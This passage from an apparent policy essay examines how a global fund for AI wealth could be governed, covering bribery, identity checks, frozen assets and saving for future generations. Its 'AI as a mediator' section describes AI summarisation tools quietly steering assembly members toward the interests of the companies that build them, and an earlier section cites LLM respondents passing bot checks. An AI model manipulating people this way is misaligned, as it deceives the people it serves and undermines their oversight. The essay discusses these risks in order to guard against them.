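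A double majority favours whatever rule is already in place. In 2020 a Swiss proposal to make companies liable for harm abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons opposed it. If a global fund began with a bad formula, either body could block a better one. The founders would need to get the first formula roughly right or give it an expiry date.

### When a government refuses the money

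The two views conflict when a government turns down money meant for its people, as elected governments sometimes do. Since 2014 the US federal government has offered to pay at least 90% of the cost when states extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer people, to more adults. Ten states had still not taken up the full offer in 2025, partly because their leaders disliked the programme and partly because of the remaining cost. In seven other states, voters overrode reluctant politicians through ballot measures.

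Autocracies offer no such remedy. After Cyclone Nargis killed more than 100,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, the military government kept most foreign aid workers out for about three weeks. It let more in after the UN secretary-general visited and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which Myanmar belongs, agreed to coordinate the relief. A suspicious government may find it easier to work with a group of neighbouring countries than with a global fund based in New York or Geneva.

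A refusal can also be reasonable. An outside institution that paid every Malawian $120 a year would have power in the country without any Malawian having elected it, and so much foreign money could unsettle the economy. A government could fairly ask for smaller payments or a slower start. A government that refuses because it wants its citizens to depend on it is harder to defend.

If the money belongs to a country's people as a group, their elected government may decline it, and the minority who wanted it have lost an ordinary political argument. If it belongs to individuals, a majority can give up its own shares but nobody else's. The second view fits an equal dividend better. Under it, the charter could let governments refuse grants and projects but not cancel anyone's personal share. If a government blocked payments, the fund would record what it owed and immediately pay people who had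 left the country. In a country of 50 million, at $25 a person per year, the fund would owe $12.5 billion after ten years of blocked payments, which a later government would have good reason to claim.

The money should not go to other countries in the meantime, because they would then profit from every refusal. But a large debt to a hostile country's citizens is also risky, since its rulers could agree to the payments and then tax them away. The fund would have to judge whether people were really receiving the money, and any government it accused of taking it would call that interference.

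Individuals may also say no. When GiveDirectly began work in Homa Bay, in western Kenya, around 2015, nearly half of the families it approached turned down the cash. Many could not believe that strangers would give money away for nothing, and some had heard that it came from a cult. Even a fund that every government had agreed to would have to persuade people like them, probably through neighbours who had already been paid.

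The most powerful refusal would come from a country that holds the money. If Congress declined to send AI wealth abroad, the law would not change even if most Americans surveyed favoured sharing it. A fund can use personal claims to decide how to divide the money it has, but those claims cannot force a state to contribute.

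## What changes when the fund holds trillions of dollars?

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from sums far smaller than a global fund would handle. A fund that held $1 trillion and withdrew 3% a year would pay out $30 billion. To pay out $1 trillion a year at that rate, it would need about $33 trillion, or 16 times what Norway's fund holds. The table compares both payouts with a real case of each method.

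| Method | Case | Sum | $30 billion is larger by a factor of | $1 trillion is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining between states | The IMF's 2021 issue of SDRs | $650 billion | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Norway's yearly withdrawal limit | $63 billion | 0.5 | 16 |
| Equal dividend | Alaska, 2026 | $760 million | 39 | 1,300 |
| Participatory budgeting | Paris, one year | $116 million | 260 | 8,600 |
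| Citizens' assembly chosen by lot | Austria's Good Council | $29 million | 1,000 | 34,000 |
| Quadratic funding | Gitcoin's biggest round | $6.1 million | 4,900 | 160,000 |

Only states and professional managers have handled trillions of dollars. Melbourne's panel advised on about A$5 billion, but the city council kept the final decision. The smaller cases are still small when added together. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, puts the total for all public goods funding schemes on Ethereum at over $150 million in six years, and some of those schemes did not use quadratic funding.

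Some problems appear only once the sums are large. Gitcoin's first round, in 2019, paid out $38,000, and its early rounds barely checked who was giving. Gitcoin co-founder Owocki (2026) argues in *Identity Infrastructure* that this worked because an attack would have cost more than it could earn. False accounts became a serious problem as Gitcoin's pools grew into the millions of dollars.

### What a vote is worth to a briber

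Austria's Good Council decided what to do with an average of €500,000 per member. If 100 people decided what to do with $100 billion, the average would be $1 billion per person, about 1,700 times as much.

If a government needed to change ten members' votes to get its country an extra 1% of the money, or $1 billion, it could pay each of them up to $100 million without losing money. It would probably offer much less. Ten bribes of $1 million would return 100 times their cost, and $1 million is about 1,400 times Malawi's annual output per person.

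A member who cares only about money will refuse a bribe if

chance of getting caught × cost of the penalty > chance of getting away with it × bribe

If a member has a 10% chance of getting caught taking a $1 million bribe, the penalty has to feel worse than losing $9 million to deter them. A long prison sentence might be enough, but a member whose own government paid the bribe may face no penalty at home.

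*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that open voting makes bribery cheaper still. The briber promises each of the 100 members $1,000 for voting as the briber wants, and $100 million if that vote decides the result. Members who believe the briber gain by accepting whether they expect a lopsided vote or a close one. If all of them accept, no single vote decides the result, and the briber pays only $100,000 in total.

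A secret ballot blocks this scheme because the briber cannot see how each member voted. The briber could still offer every member $1 million if the briber's side wins. That would cost $100 million, ten times as much as before, but still only a tenth of the $1 billion gain. Bribers can also pay people not to vote. Cox and Kousser found in *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981) that after New York adopted the secret ballot in the 1890s, party workers in rural areas shifted towards paying the other side's supporters to stay at home. A fund's assembly would need substitutes ready to replace absent members.

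Short terms give bribers less time to find members and build relationships with them. The best evidence comes from mayors, and it is mixed. In Italy, Coviello and Gagliarducci found in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017) that an extra term for a mayor led to fewer bidders for town contracts and higher costs. In Brazil, Ferraz and Finan found in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) that mayors who could run again stole 27% less than mayors in their last term. People chosen by lot are always in their last term, so short terms limit their time with bribers but don't give them the prospect of re-election as a reason not to steal.

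Splitting the decision among many panels seems a stronger defence against bribery. If 100 panels of 100 people each divided $1 billion, each member's vote would account for $10 million. The fund could also assign grant applications to panels by lot on the morning of the vote. A briber who wanted a particular grant would not know which members to pay and would have to approach all 10,000. At Austrian rates, paying the members to serve for six weekends would cost about $83 million, or 0.08% of the $100 billion. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against real bribers.

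The formula that divides money between countries is a single decision, so a fund can't split it this way. The fund could instead require two assemblies, meeting separately, to approve the same formula. A briber would then need to corrupt both assemblies to push a change through, but only one to block it.

Audits have the best evidence for reducing corruption, but the studies, from Brazilian local governments and Indonesian road building, cover people who spend money, not people who allocate it. Bribing a panel member would leave fewer traces than stealing from a road project. The fund could audit members' finances for some years after they serve, although foreign prosecutors with power over banks, not auditors, exposed the 1MDB theft.

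### Proving that each person is real

According to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, more than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. If the fund paid everyone an equal dividend of $120 a year, about $96 billion of the roughly $1 trillion total would belong to people who could not prove who they were.

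People without official identification are mostly the people a global fund would want to reach first. About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have official identification, and in nine countries there the figure is below 70%. In Niger the gap between men and women reaches 20 percentage points. Many people without identification also cannot buy a SIM card, so they cannot use mobile money.

Voting or receiving money online also requires a digital ID that works for online transactions, which some 2.9 billion people lack. Eichholtzer (2026), in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, counts 89 countries that offer an advanced digital ID. But in the countries with such systems that the World Bank surveyed, only 32% of adults had a digital ID and 23% had used it.

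India has shown that a poor country can identify more than a billion people using fingerprints and eye scans. The effect of such a system on welfare depends on how officials use it. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that biometric cards in Andhra Pradesh cut theft from a public works programme by about 40%. In Jharkhand, the same researchers found that compulsory fingerprint checks for food rations did not at first reduce theft, and that people who had not yet linked an ID to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

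A global fund could rely on national systems like India's, but nothing would stop a person with two passports from enrolling twice. Catching this would require comparing everyone with everyone else, which takes about 34 billion billion comparisons for 8.3 billion people. If the scanner wrongly matched two strangers once in a trillion comparisons, it would produce about 34 million false matches, and each would lock a real person out until somebody checked the case. Comparing people only within their own country would cut the false matches to a little over two million, but it would miss people who enrolled in two countries.

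The best-known private alternative is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded. A device photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code and checks that nobody has enrolled with the same code. A credential on the person's phone then proves they are a unique human without giving their name. World aims to scan a billion people, but it had reached fewer than 20 million by the end of 2025, or about 0.2% of humanity. It raised another $52.5 million in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Sam Altman's World Network Just Raised Another $52.5 Million* (2026).

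In October, World launched tools for banks that combine checks for a live person with cryptographic credentials, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) notes that the company did not name a bank that had started using them.

Regulators have resisted this kind of business. Brazil banned World from paying people for scans in January 2025, and in May a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Thailand ordered a similar deletion in November. Another company, the British identity firm Yoti, stopped offering its ID app in Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). An appeal could bring the app back.

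The Brazilian regulator's objection, that a poor person who is paid for an eye scan has not freely agreed to it, would also apply to a global fund. A dividend that requires a scan would be a much larger payment for one. The fund would need another way to enrol people, such as a statement from several neighbours who have already enrolled, even though these are easier to fake. Using World itself would raise a different problem, because the head of a company that pays into the fund would have helped create the list of who counts as a person.

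Owocki argues that the cost of faking a person is falling faster than the cost of detecting one, because language models can write convincing profiles and build up a credible history of activity. Checks on linked accounts cut suspicious activity at Gitcoin by only about 60%. In a 2023 experiment on a social network, a matching pool of just $10,000 attracted fake accounts almost immediately.

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch bots. Each completed survey cost about five cents, compared with the $1.50 typically paid to a human respondent. An online vote that relied on behavior to tell people from bots would fail in the same way.

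In-person checks are harder for AI to beat, but they depend on honest officials. At a 3% discount rate, a false identity that draws $120 a year forever is worth about $4,000 today. That is several years' income in rural Malawi, and a village registrar could create hundreds of false identities. Nigeria's government removed almost 24,000 false names from its payroll in 2016. If 1% of the names on a worldwide list were false, about $10 billion of every $1 trillion paid out would go to them.

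Even a perfect scanner could not stop a real person from selling their account. This is a bigger risk for voting than for the dividend, because a person gives up much less by selling a vote than by selling a dividend of $120 a year.

### How much money can a poor country absorb?

*The Millennium Challenge Account* (Clemens and Radelet, 2003) puts most estimates of the point at which more aid stops helping between 15% and 45% of national output. These estimates come from comparing countries, which is a weak method, and mostly concern aid to governments. Still, an equal dividend from $1 trillion would be about 17% of Malawi's output, near the bottom of that range, while a dividend for the poorest alone would be nearly 90%, far above it.

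Money from abroad makes a whole country richer by letting it import more goods. This happens if the central bank sells importers the dollars that families exchange for kwacha. If the bank keeps the dollars, families have more kwacha to spend, but the country has no additional goods for them to buy.

*The Macroeconomics of Scaling Up Aid* (Berg, Aiyar and colleagues, 2007) studied five African countries where aid had jumped, including Ethiopia and Uganda, and found little of the rise in currency values that economists had feared. This was mainly because central banks had held back many of the dollars, partly to protect exporters, so much of the aid was never spent on imports. The fear was reasonable. *Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth* (Rajan and Subramanian, 2011) found that where aid was larger, industries that depend on exports grew more slowly than other industries.

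Exchange rates also give a government an easy way to take part of the dividend. In 2025 a dollar bought more than twice as many kwacha on Malawi's black market as at the official rate. If the fund had to pay through banks at the official rate, a dividend of $120 would have been worth less than $60 to the person who got it. Whoever was allowed to buy dollars at that rate would have gained the difference, with no tax and no visible theft. The fund could insist on a market rate or pay in dollars, but some governments would refuse both.

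Cash payments can raise local prices where goods are slow to arrive. They barely raised prices in the Kenyan villages, which traders could reach easily. In *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied a programme in the Philippines that covered most families in some villages. Fresh foods such as eggs cost 6% to 8% more there, and more children were stunted in the families that did not qualify. An equal dividend would pay everyone, which is a good argument for it in remote places.

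A fund could start by paying perhaps 5% of a country's output and raise the payment each year while watching prices and the exchange rate. In Malawi that would be about $35 a person in the first year. With a slow start, people who could have eaten better this year would have to wait, but stopping suddenly would be worse. Aid was worth about 40% of Afghanistan's output before the Taliban took power in August 2021. Most of the aid then stopped, other governments froze the country's reserves, and the economy shrank by about a quarter in two years.

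### Who could freeze the money?

Wherever a fund keeps its money, the government there can freeze it. Three states have had their money frozen this way since 2011, and none has recovered all of it.

**Afghanistan.** In 2022 the United States moved half of the $7 billion in Afghan central bank reserves it had frozen to a new foundation in Geneva, the Fund for the Afghan People, whose board includes a US government representative. *Why Afghanistan's reserves remain stuck in Switzerland*, by Swissinfo, reports that the foundation had paid out nothing more than two years after it began. Its assets had grown to $4.11 billion by the end of 2025, roughly $95 for every Afghan (Afghan Fund, 2026). The board did not approve a policy for paying out money until June 2026, almost four years after the foundation was set up, and the published decisions from that meeting include no payments.

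The other half of the reserves is still in New York, where terrorism victims with court judgments against the Taliban want to collect from it. In March 2026 a federal appeals court voted 8 to 5 not to reconsider a ruling against them, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026) explains. The ruling treats the reserves as the property of a foreign state's central bank, which American law generally protects from creditors. In June the claimants asked for more time to go to the Supreme Court, according to the *Havlish Applicants' Motion for 60-Day Extension* (2026). This protection has so far kept private claimants from collecting, but it has not lifted the U.S. government's freeze.

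The UN Security Council froze the foreign assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011 to stop Muammar al-Qadhafi from plundering them during the civil war. Qadhafi fell within months, but at least half of the fund's roughly $70 billion is still frozen. International Crisis Group's *Frozen Billions* (2025) calls this "a fluke of history". The Council unfroze the central bank's assets in December 2011 but not the wealth fund's, because the fund had no board and its head had served under Qadhafi. Rival governments then fought over the country, and nobody wanted to hand the money to either.

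Billions of dollars sat in cash and lost value to inflation. A dollar that earned nothing from 2011 would have lost about 30% of its buying power by 2025. In January 2025 the Council let the fund reinvest its cash, as long as the proceeds stayed frozen too. A resolution in April 2026 kept the freeze and allowed a change of custodian bank, according to UNifeed's *UN / Libya Sanctions* (2026). The resolution also backed an audit. UNSMIL, the UN's mission in Libya, describes the audit as a check on where the money is and what it is worth, which were still in doubt after 15 years.

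Western governments froze about €260 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and more than €193 billion of that is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Use Russia's Frozen Assets*. Euroclear earned €3.6 billion on the Russian assets in 2026 through late October (Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026)). In December 2025 the EU failed to agree on lending the assets to Ukraine and lent €90 billion of its own instead, but it "reserves its right" to use the assets for repayment (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU leaders agree on €90bn loan for Ukraine* (2025)).

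Belgium led the opposition because it expected Russia to sue. The European Central Bank feared that other countries would move their savings out of the euro. In September, Liboreiro (2026) reported in *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* that Sweden, Poland and others were trying again. One proposal would move the money to a custodian owned by the EU. Dixon, Buchheit and Singh (2026) argue in *EU should move Russian account out of Belgium to gain strategic options* that Russia would then have no single country to threaten. They compare the move to the transfer of Iraqi assets to New York after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

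Europe's caution is mildly encouraging for a global fund, because governments have not taken Russia's money even though the war gave them an unusually strong reason to. But a freeze achieves much of what seizure does, and it is far easier to impose. The EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (December 2025) describes its ban on transfers as temporary and reversible, but the ban can last until Russia ends the war and pays for the damage. The regulation also treats the cash that builds up at Euroclear under the ban as not belonging to Russia's central bank. A global fund that relied on immunity for its "property" could lose a dispute over whether the cash in its custodian's accounts belonged to it.

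A treaty could protect the fund's assets more strongly than the customary international law that covers state property. The IMF's founding articles make its assets, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", immune from seizure by governments, legislatures and courts, and free them from restrictions and controls. That wording covers a freeze. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, has similar protection. It holds the Afghan Fund's account, according to the United States Institute of Peace.

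Such a promise protects the fund only while the host is willing to keep it. Under American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, so Congress could revoke the immunity. It has never done this to the IMF, perhaps because the United States has a veto there and little reason to attack it. A treaty also could not stop a government from taxing or regulating the AI companies so heavily that their shares lost much of their value.

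Because absolute immunity would also protect thieves who gained control of the fund, the charter could allow a freeze that ends automatically after six months unless most contributors and most recipients renew it. Whether a freeze ends or continues by default matters a great deal. The freeze on Libyan assets lasts until the Security Council votes to end it, and any of the five permanent members can veto that. The EU's freeze on Russian assets used to lapse every six months unless all members agreed to renew it. SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, notes that the December rule removed these national vetoes, which made the freeze much easier to keep.

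### AI as a mediator

AI tools might connect the 200 or so small discussion groups that an assembly of 1,000 people would need. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, built a system called the Habermas Machine for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
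3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks one.
4. Members criticise the winning draft in writing, and the system revises it.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Results were similar with 200 people recruited by a specialist organisation to resemble the British population. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive, so the study doesn't show that the machine beats a professional. The machine also did not check facts, and nobody's money was at stake, which makes agreeing on a paragraph about childcare policy much easier than agreeing on who gets $17 billion.

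Newer projects have involved many more people. In early 2025, almost 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, about a tenth of the population, proposed some 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. Google's AI tools sorted and summarised the results. This scale would suit a global assembly of 1,000. But the residents only voted on each other's ideas, without hearing evidence or discussing what anything would cost.

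*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) addresses another weakness, which is that a single summary of 1,000 people's views tends to leave out what small groups think. The researchers had a language model write five statements for 100 people, chosen so that any fifth of the group with similar views would have one that suited it. This resembles equal shares, but it divides places in the summary instead of money. In a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of the 100 people said the five statements captured their view mostly or perfectly. In an assembly on AI wealth, members from small island states could make up less than a fifth, or even a fiftieth, of the group, so their views could still be left out.

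The danger is that whoever runs the tool can steer people without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their writing favoured that side more, and so did their answers in a later survey. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that worked also tended to make them less accurate.

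A mediator is even better placed to influence members than a chatbot that argues openly, because it decides which of the other members' ideas each person sees. The companies that build the best models would also have a strong reason to use that influence, because the fund would own their shares. A summary that slightly softened the members' demands for strict safety rules could be worth billions of dollars to those companies, and each member would see only a paragraph that seemed reasonable.

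The fund could publish every original statement so that anyone could check the summaries. It could run the same statements through tools from two rival companies, although models trained on similar data may share the same biases. It could also have some of the groups work with human facilitators and no AI. If the groups with AI repeatedly reached conclusions closer to the companies' interests than the groups without it, the fund would have good reason to stop using the tool.

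## Who speaks for people not yet born?

About 130 million babies are born each year, so more people will probably be born in the rest of this century than are alive today. A lasting global fund would have to serve them too. They cannot take part in any of the methods, but some methods protect them better than others.

A sovereign wealth fund does the most for people not yet born, because its withdrawal limit keeps money in reserve even when no one is thinking about the future. This works only while politicians respect the limit, and Norway's parliament could vote to exceed its own in any budget.

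Participatory budgeting lets living voters decide how to spend the whole budget. People born later benefit when voters choose something durable, such as the sewers that Brazilian residents asked for. But equal shares divides control of the budget among living voters only, so a project that would mostly help people not yet born depends on those voters' generosity.

Quadratic funding gives too little money to long-lived projects. Suppose a flood wall would benefit people born later as much as people alive now. If givers care only about their own benefit, funding stops when the last dollar brings them $1 of benefit in total. That dollar also brings $1 of benefit to people born later, so the wall ends up too low.

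A lottery can only pick people who are alive now. Extra seats for the young would come closest to representing people not yet born, since a 16-year-old today may well be alive in 2095. A citizens' assembly at least has time to consider future generations, and Norway's panel, whose question mentioned them, recommended an official to speak for them. If the organisers leave future generations out of the question, an assembly might never discuss them.

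A global dividend has no built-in protection for people not yet born either, because each payment goes to whoever is alive that year. Ministers who negotiate for their states usually leave office within a few years.

### How much can a lasting fund spend?

Suppose the founders want each later person to receive the same yearly amount as people today, after inflation. The fund then has to grow as fast as the population, so it can spend only what is left of its return after that growth:

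share spent each year = return after inflation − population growth

With a 3% return and 0.5% population growth, the fund can spend 2.5% of its value each year. A $10 trillion fund would pay out $250 billion in the first year, or about $30 for each of 8.3 billion people. The table compares this with two higher spending rates.

| Share of the fund spent each year | Per person, first year | After 50 years | After 100 years |
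|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 3% | $36 | $28 | $22 |
| 5% | $60 | $17 | $5 |

Spending the full 3% return keeps the fund the same size, but more people share it every year. Spending 5% a year would give people twice as much today as spending 2.5%, but after about 28 years they would receive less.

Both numbers in the formula are guesses. If the return were 2%, a fund that kept spending 2.5% would pay only $11 a person after a century. Population growth should also slow. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, after which the fund could spend its whole return. The founders could have independent actuaries recalculate the limit every ten years.

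The spending rate also affects how countries share the money. Africa has about 19% of the world's people now and would have about 37% in 2100 on the same projections, while China's share would fall from 17% to 6%. Under an equal dividend, saving more money for later would therefore increase Africa's share and reduce China's. A Chinese government that cared only about its own citizens would want the fund to spend early.

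### Would saving take money from the poor and give it to the rich?

The main argument against saving is that future generations may be much richer. If income per person grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, they would be more than 100 times as rich in 50 years. A fund that saved for them would withhold money from people living on $3 a day so that their wealthy descendants could have a little more.

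Economists often judge this with a rule that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Saving does more good than spending if

return > impatience + (drop-off × growth in income per person)

Impatience is how much less a person's welfare counts, per year, just because it comes later. Drop-off is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If drop-off is 1, an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

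Small changes in these numbers can reverse the answer. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics set impatience at 0.1% and drop-off at 1. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% and 2 in a 2007 model. With growth of 2%, Stern's numbers require a return of 2.1% and Nordhaus's require 5.5%. A fund that earned 3% should therefore save under Stern's numbers and spend under Nordhaus's.

Faster growth weakens the case for saving, but it would probably also raise the fund's return. At 10% growth, with no impatience, saving would be worthwhile only if the fund earned more than 10% when drop-off is 1, or more than 20% when it is 2. Shares in the companies that caused the growth might earn more than 10% for a while.

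It also matters whose income grows. Malawi's income per person has barely risen in recent years, and an AI boom in California might not change that. If the fund mainly paid the poorest people of each period, the relevant growth rate would be theirs, which could be close to zero. Saving would then move money from poor people today to equally poor people later.

**Risk.** A dollar invested at 3% grows to about $4.40 in 50 years. Suppose people will then be ten times as rich as today, and drop-off is 1. The $4.40 would do as much good as 44 cents today, so the fund should spend now. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that people end up half as rich as today, in which case the $4.40 would do as much good as $8.80 now. The average over both futures, weighted by their chances, is about $1.27, so the fund should save.

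This works only if the fund keeps its value in the bad future. If it lost half its value in the same disaster, the average would fall to about 83 cents and spending would again be the better choice. AI shares would do well if AI replaced workers and wages collapsed, which is when people would need the money most, but badly if a war or an AI accident wrecked the economy.

Some spending on living people also helps people born later. A Kenyan baby who survives because the family received cash may live into the 2090s, and an epidemic warning system also protects people not yet born. The interests of living and future people therefore conflict most over spending that has no lasting benefit, though such spending may still be the best use of the money when someone is hungry.

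As a compromise, a $10 trillion fund could spend 1% a year on top of the 2.5%, and use that extra $100 billion only for people in extreme poverty. That is close to the roughly $120 billion it might cost to bring everyone up to $3 a day. If the extra payments ran for 20 years and then stopped, everyone after that would get about $25 a year instead of $30. Many people would think that reduction fair, though politicians might find it hard to stop the payments on time.

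### What people leave for strangers

Laboratory games show how people treat those who come after them. In one, run by Hauser, Rand and colleagues for *Cooperating with the future* (2014), five strangers shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

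About 68% of the players took no more than their fair share of ten units. That didn't save most of the pools, because one player who takes 20 units empties the pool for good even if the other four take ten each. Of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group, only four survived, and no fourth group received a full pool.

The researchers then let groups vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone in the group received the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools now lasted until the game ended. Three moderate players could overrule two greedy ones, and people who feared that others would grab the money no longer had a reason to grab it first.

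Voting worked only when it bound everyone. In another version, three players followed the vote and two took what they liked. In simulations of 15 generations based on the players' actual choices, 84% of pools survived with a full vote and 1.5% with a partial one. In a global fund, a country that can leave and take its share of the capital is most like a player outside the vote. The charter could let countries leave but make them forfeit that share.

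The basic result has held up in a replication. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 prominent studies and found the original effect in 13 of them. According to FORRT's replication database, the experiment in *Cooperating with the future* was one of the 13.

A real fund would not know its exact safe limit, because nobody knows future returns. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran the game with a limit of 40 units and told some players only that it lay between 30 and 50.

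| | Pools refilled without voting | Pools refilled with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Players knew the limit | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Players knew only a range | 23.1% | 84.6% |

These percentages come from only 83 groups, so the differences between the two rows could easily be chance, but the effect of voting is too large to be chance.

Generosity cost players little in these games. In the later study, taking a fair share instead of the maximum cost a player 60 cents. Choosing a 2.5% payout from a $10 trillion fund over a 5% payout would cost each living person $30 a year, which is at least ten days' income for someone in extreme poverty. The players also decided for themselves, and Balmford and colleagues point to earlier work in which cooperation fell when people elected representatives to decide for them.

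Other changes to the game help less reliably. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that letting players punish others in their own group only partly solved the problem. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), people left more when they had a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves, but this effect disappeared when they could hear recordings of people chatting. The inheritance result is a reason to give young people extra seats in a fund's assembly, since they will live with its decisions the longest.

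### Future foreigners

Most people a global fund would serve in 2080 will be foreigners to any given voter, and voters seem to care less about future foreigners than about future compatriots. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) asked 1,781 Japanese people to imagine choosing between 3,600 points and 2,700. Taking the larger amount would cut what a later player could earn by 900 points. When the later players would be Japanese, 54% of people took the smaller amount, compared with 42% when they did not know the later players' nationality and 27% when the later players would be Chinese.

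Japan and China have a difficult history, so other pairs of countries might show a smaller gap. The choice was also hypothetical. But the researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern in a study with real bonuses, where the other group was only people who preferred a different painter. In that study, 58% made the sacrifice for their own group, 49% for unknown people and 41% for the other group.

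This is bad news for a global fund, because Japanese voters who would limit spending for their grandchildren's sake might not do so if they thought most of the savings would go to other countries. The researchers did not test how people choose when the money is for everyone on Earth, the case that matters most here.

### Speaking as a resident of 2060

In Future Design, a method the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed in Japan, some participants take the role of people who will live decades from now. Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, has used it since 2015, with some residents speaking as inhabitants of 2060 in discussions of the town's plans. The groups speaking for 2060 tended to be more willing to take on slow and costly problems.

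Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, review the experiments. In the first, groups of three had ten minutes to choose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. The option that left more for later groups was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups in which one member represented later generations.

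The method can also work when people decide alone. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), participants imagined themselves in the next generation and wrote down what they would ask of the present one. Doing this before choosing from their own position made them about 16% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

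In an online survey of about 1,000 people in Taiwan, Kuo and colleagues tested whether thinking about the future changes people's choices on a real policy. Those who first answered five questions about life in the future were 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax over the existing scheme without one, though none of the participants had to pay the tax.

The results have been weaker elsewhere. In Bangladesh the method worked in the countryside but had little effect in cities, and in another study it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. So it has a better record of changing what people say or choose in a group than of getting them to give their own money.

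At little cost, a fund's assembly could ask a third of its members to speak for people living in 2080, including people in other countries. Nobody seems to have tested whether playing a future foreigner reduces the bias that Imada and colleagues found.

### Guardians with real jobs

Several countries have given an official or a committee the permanent job of defending the interests of people not yet born. The United Nations University calls them "guardians" of future generations. These guardians differ greatly in their powers and in how long they have lasted.

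| Guardian | Main power | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Demand information and comment on bills, which could delay them | Parliament left the post empty from 2006 and then abolished it |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Investigate complaints and take part in court cases | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Respond to a report on the long term that the government writes each parliamentary term | Permanent since 2000 |
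| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer publicly | Still in office |

The two guardian offices that could obstruct a government lasted the shortest time. Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which came close to a veto at the end of a budget debate. Members of parliament complained about the interference and the cost, and did not appoint a successor. Hungary's first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, took on hundreds of complaints and opposed a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj wine region. A new constitution then merged the office into a larger one.

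Finland's committee is made up of 17 members of parliament and poses no threat to anyone. It has lasted more than 30 years, but it is hard to find a law or budget that it clearly changed. Four cases are too few to prove that powerful guardians are removed sooner, especially since Hungary's government weakened many other checks on itself at the same time. Still, anyone designing a guardian for a global fund should expect politicians to try to remove an effective one.

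The best-known example of a decision that a guardian may have changed comes from Wales. In 2019 the Welsh government rejected a £1.4 billion motorway around the city of Newport, which Sophie Howe, the first future generations commissioner, had opposed. Ministers cited the cost and the damage to nature, so Howe's opposition was one influence among several.

The rejection, an apparent success for the guardian, is now in doubt after seven years. In October 2026 a new government announced an 18-month study of road improvements near Newport, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road options* (2026). That morning the current commissioner, Derek Walker, had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. Two weeks later Labour,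 which had axed the earlier plans, drew criticism for calling for a relief road, as Groves (2026) reports in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*.

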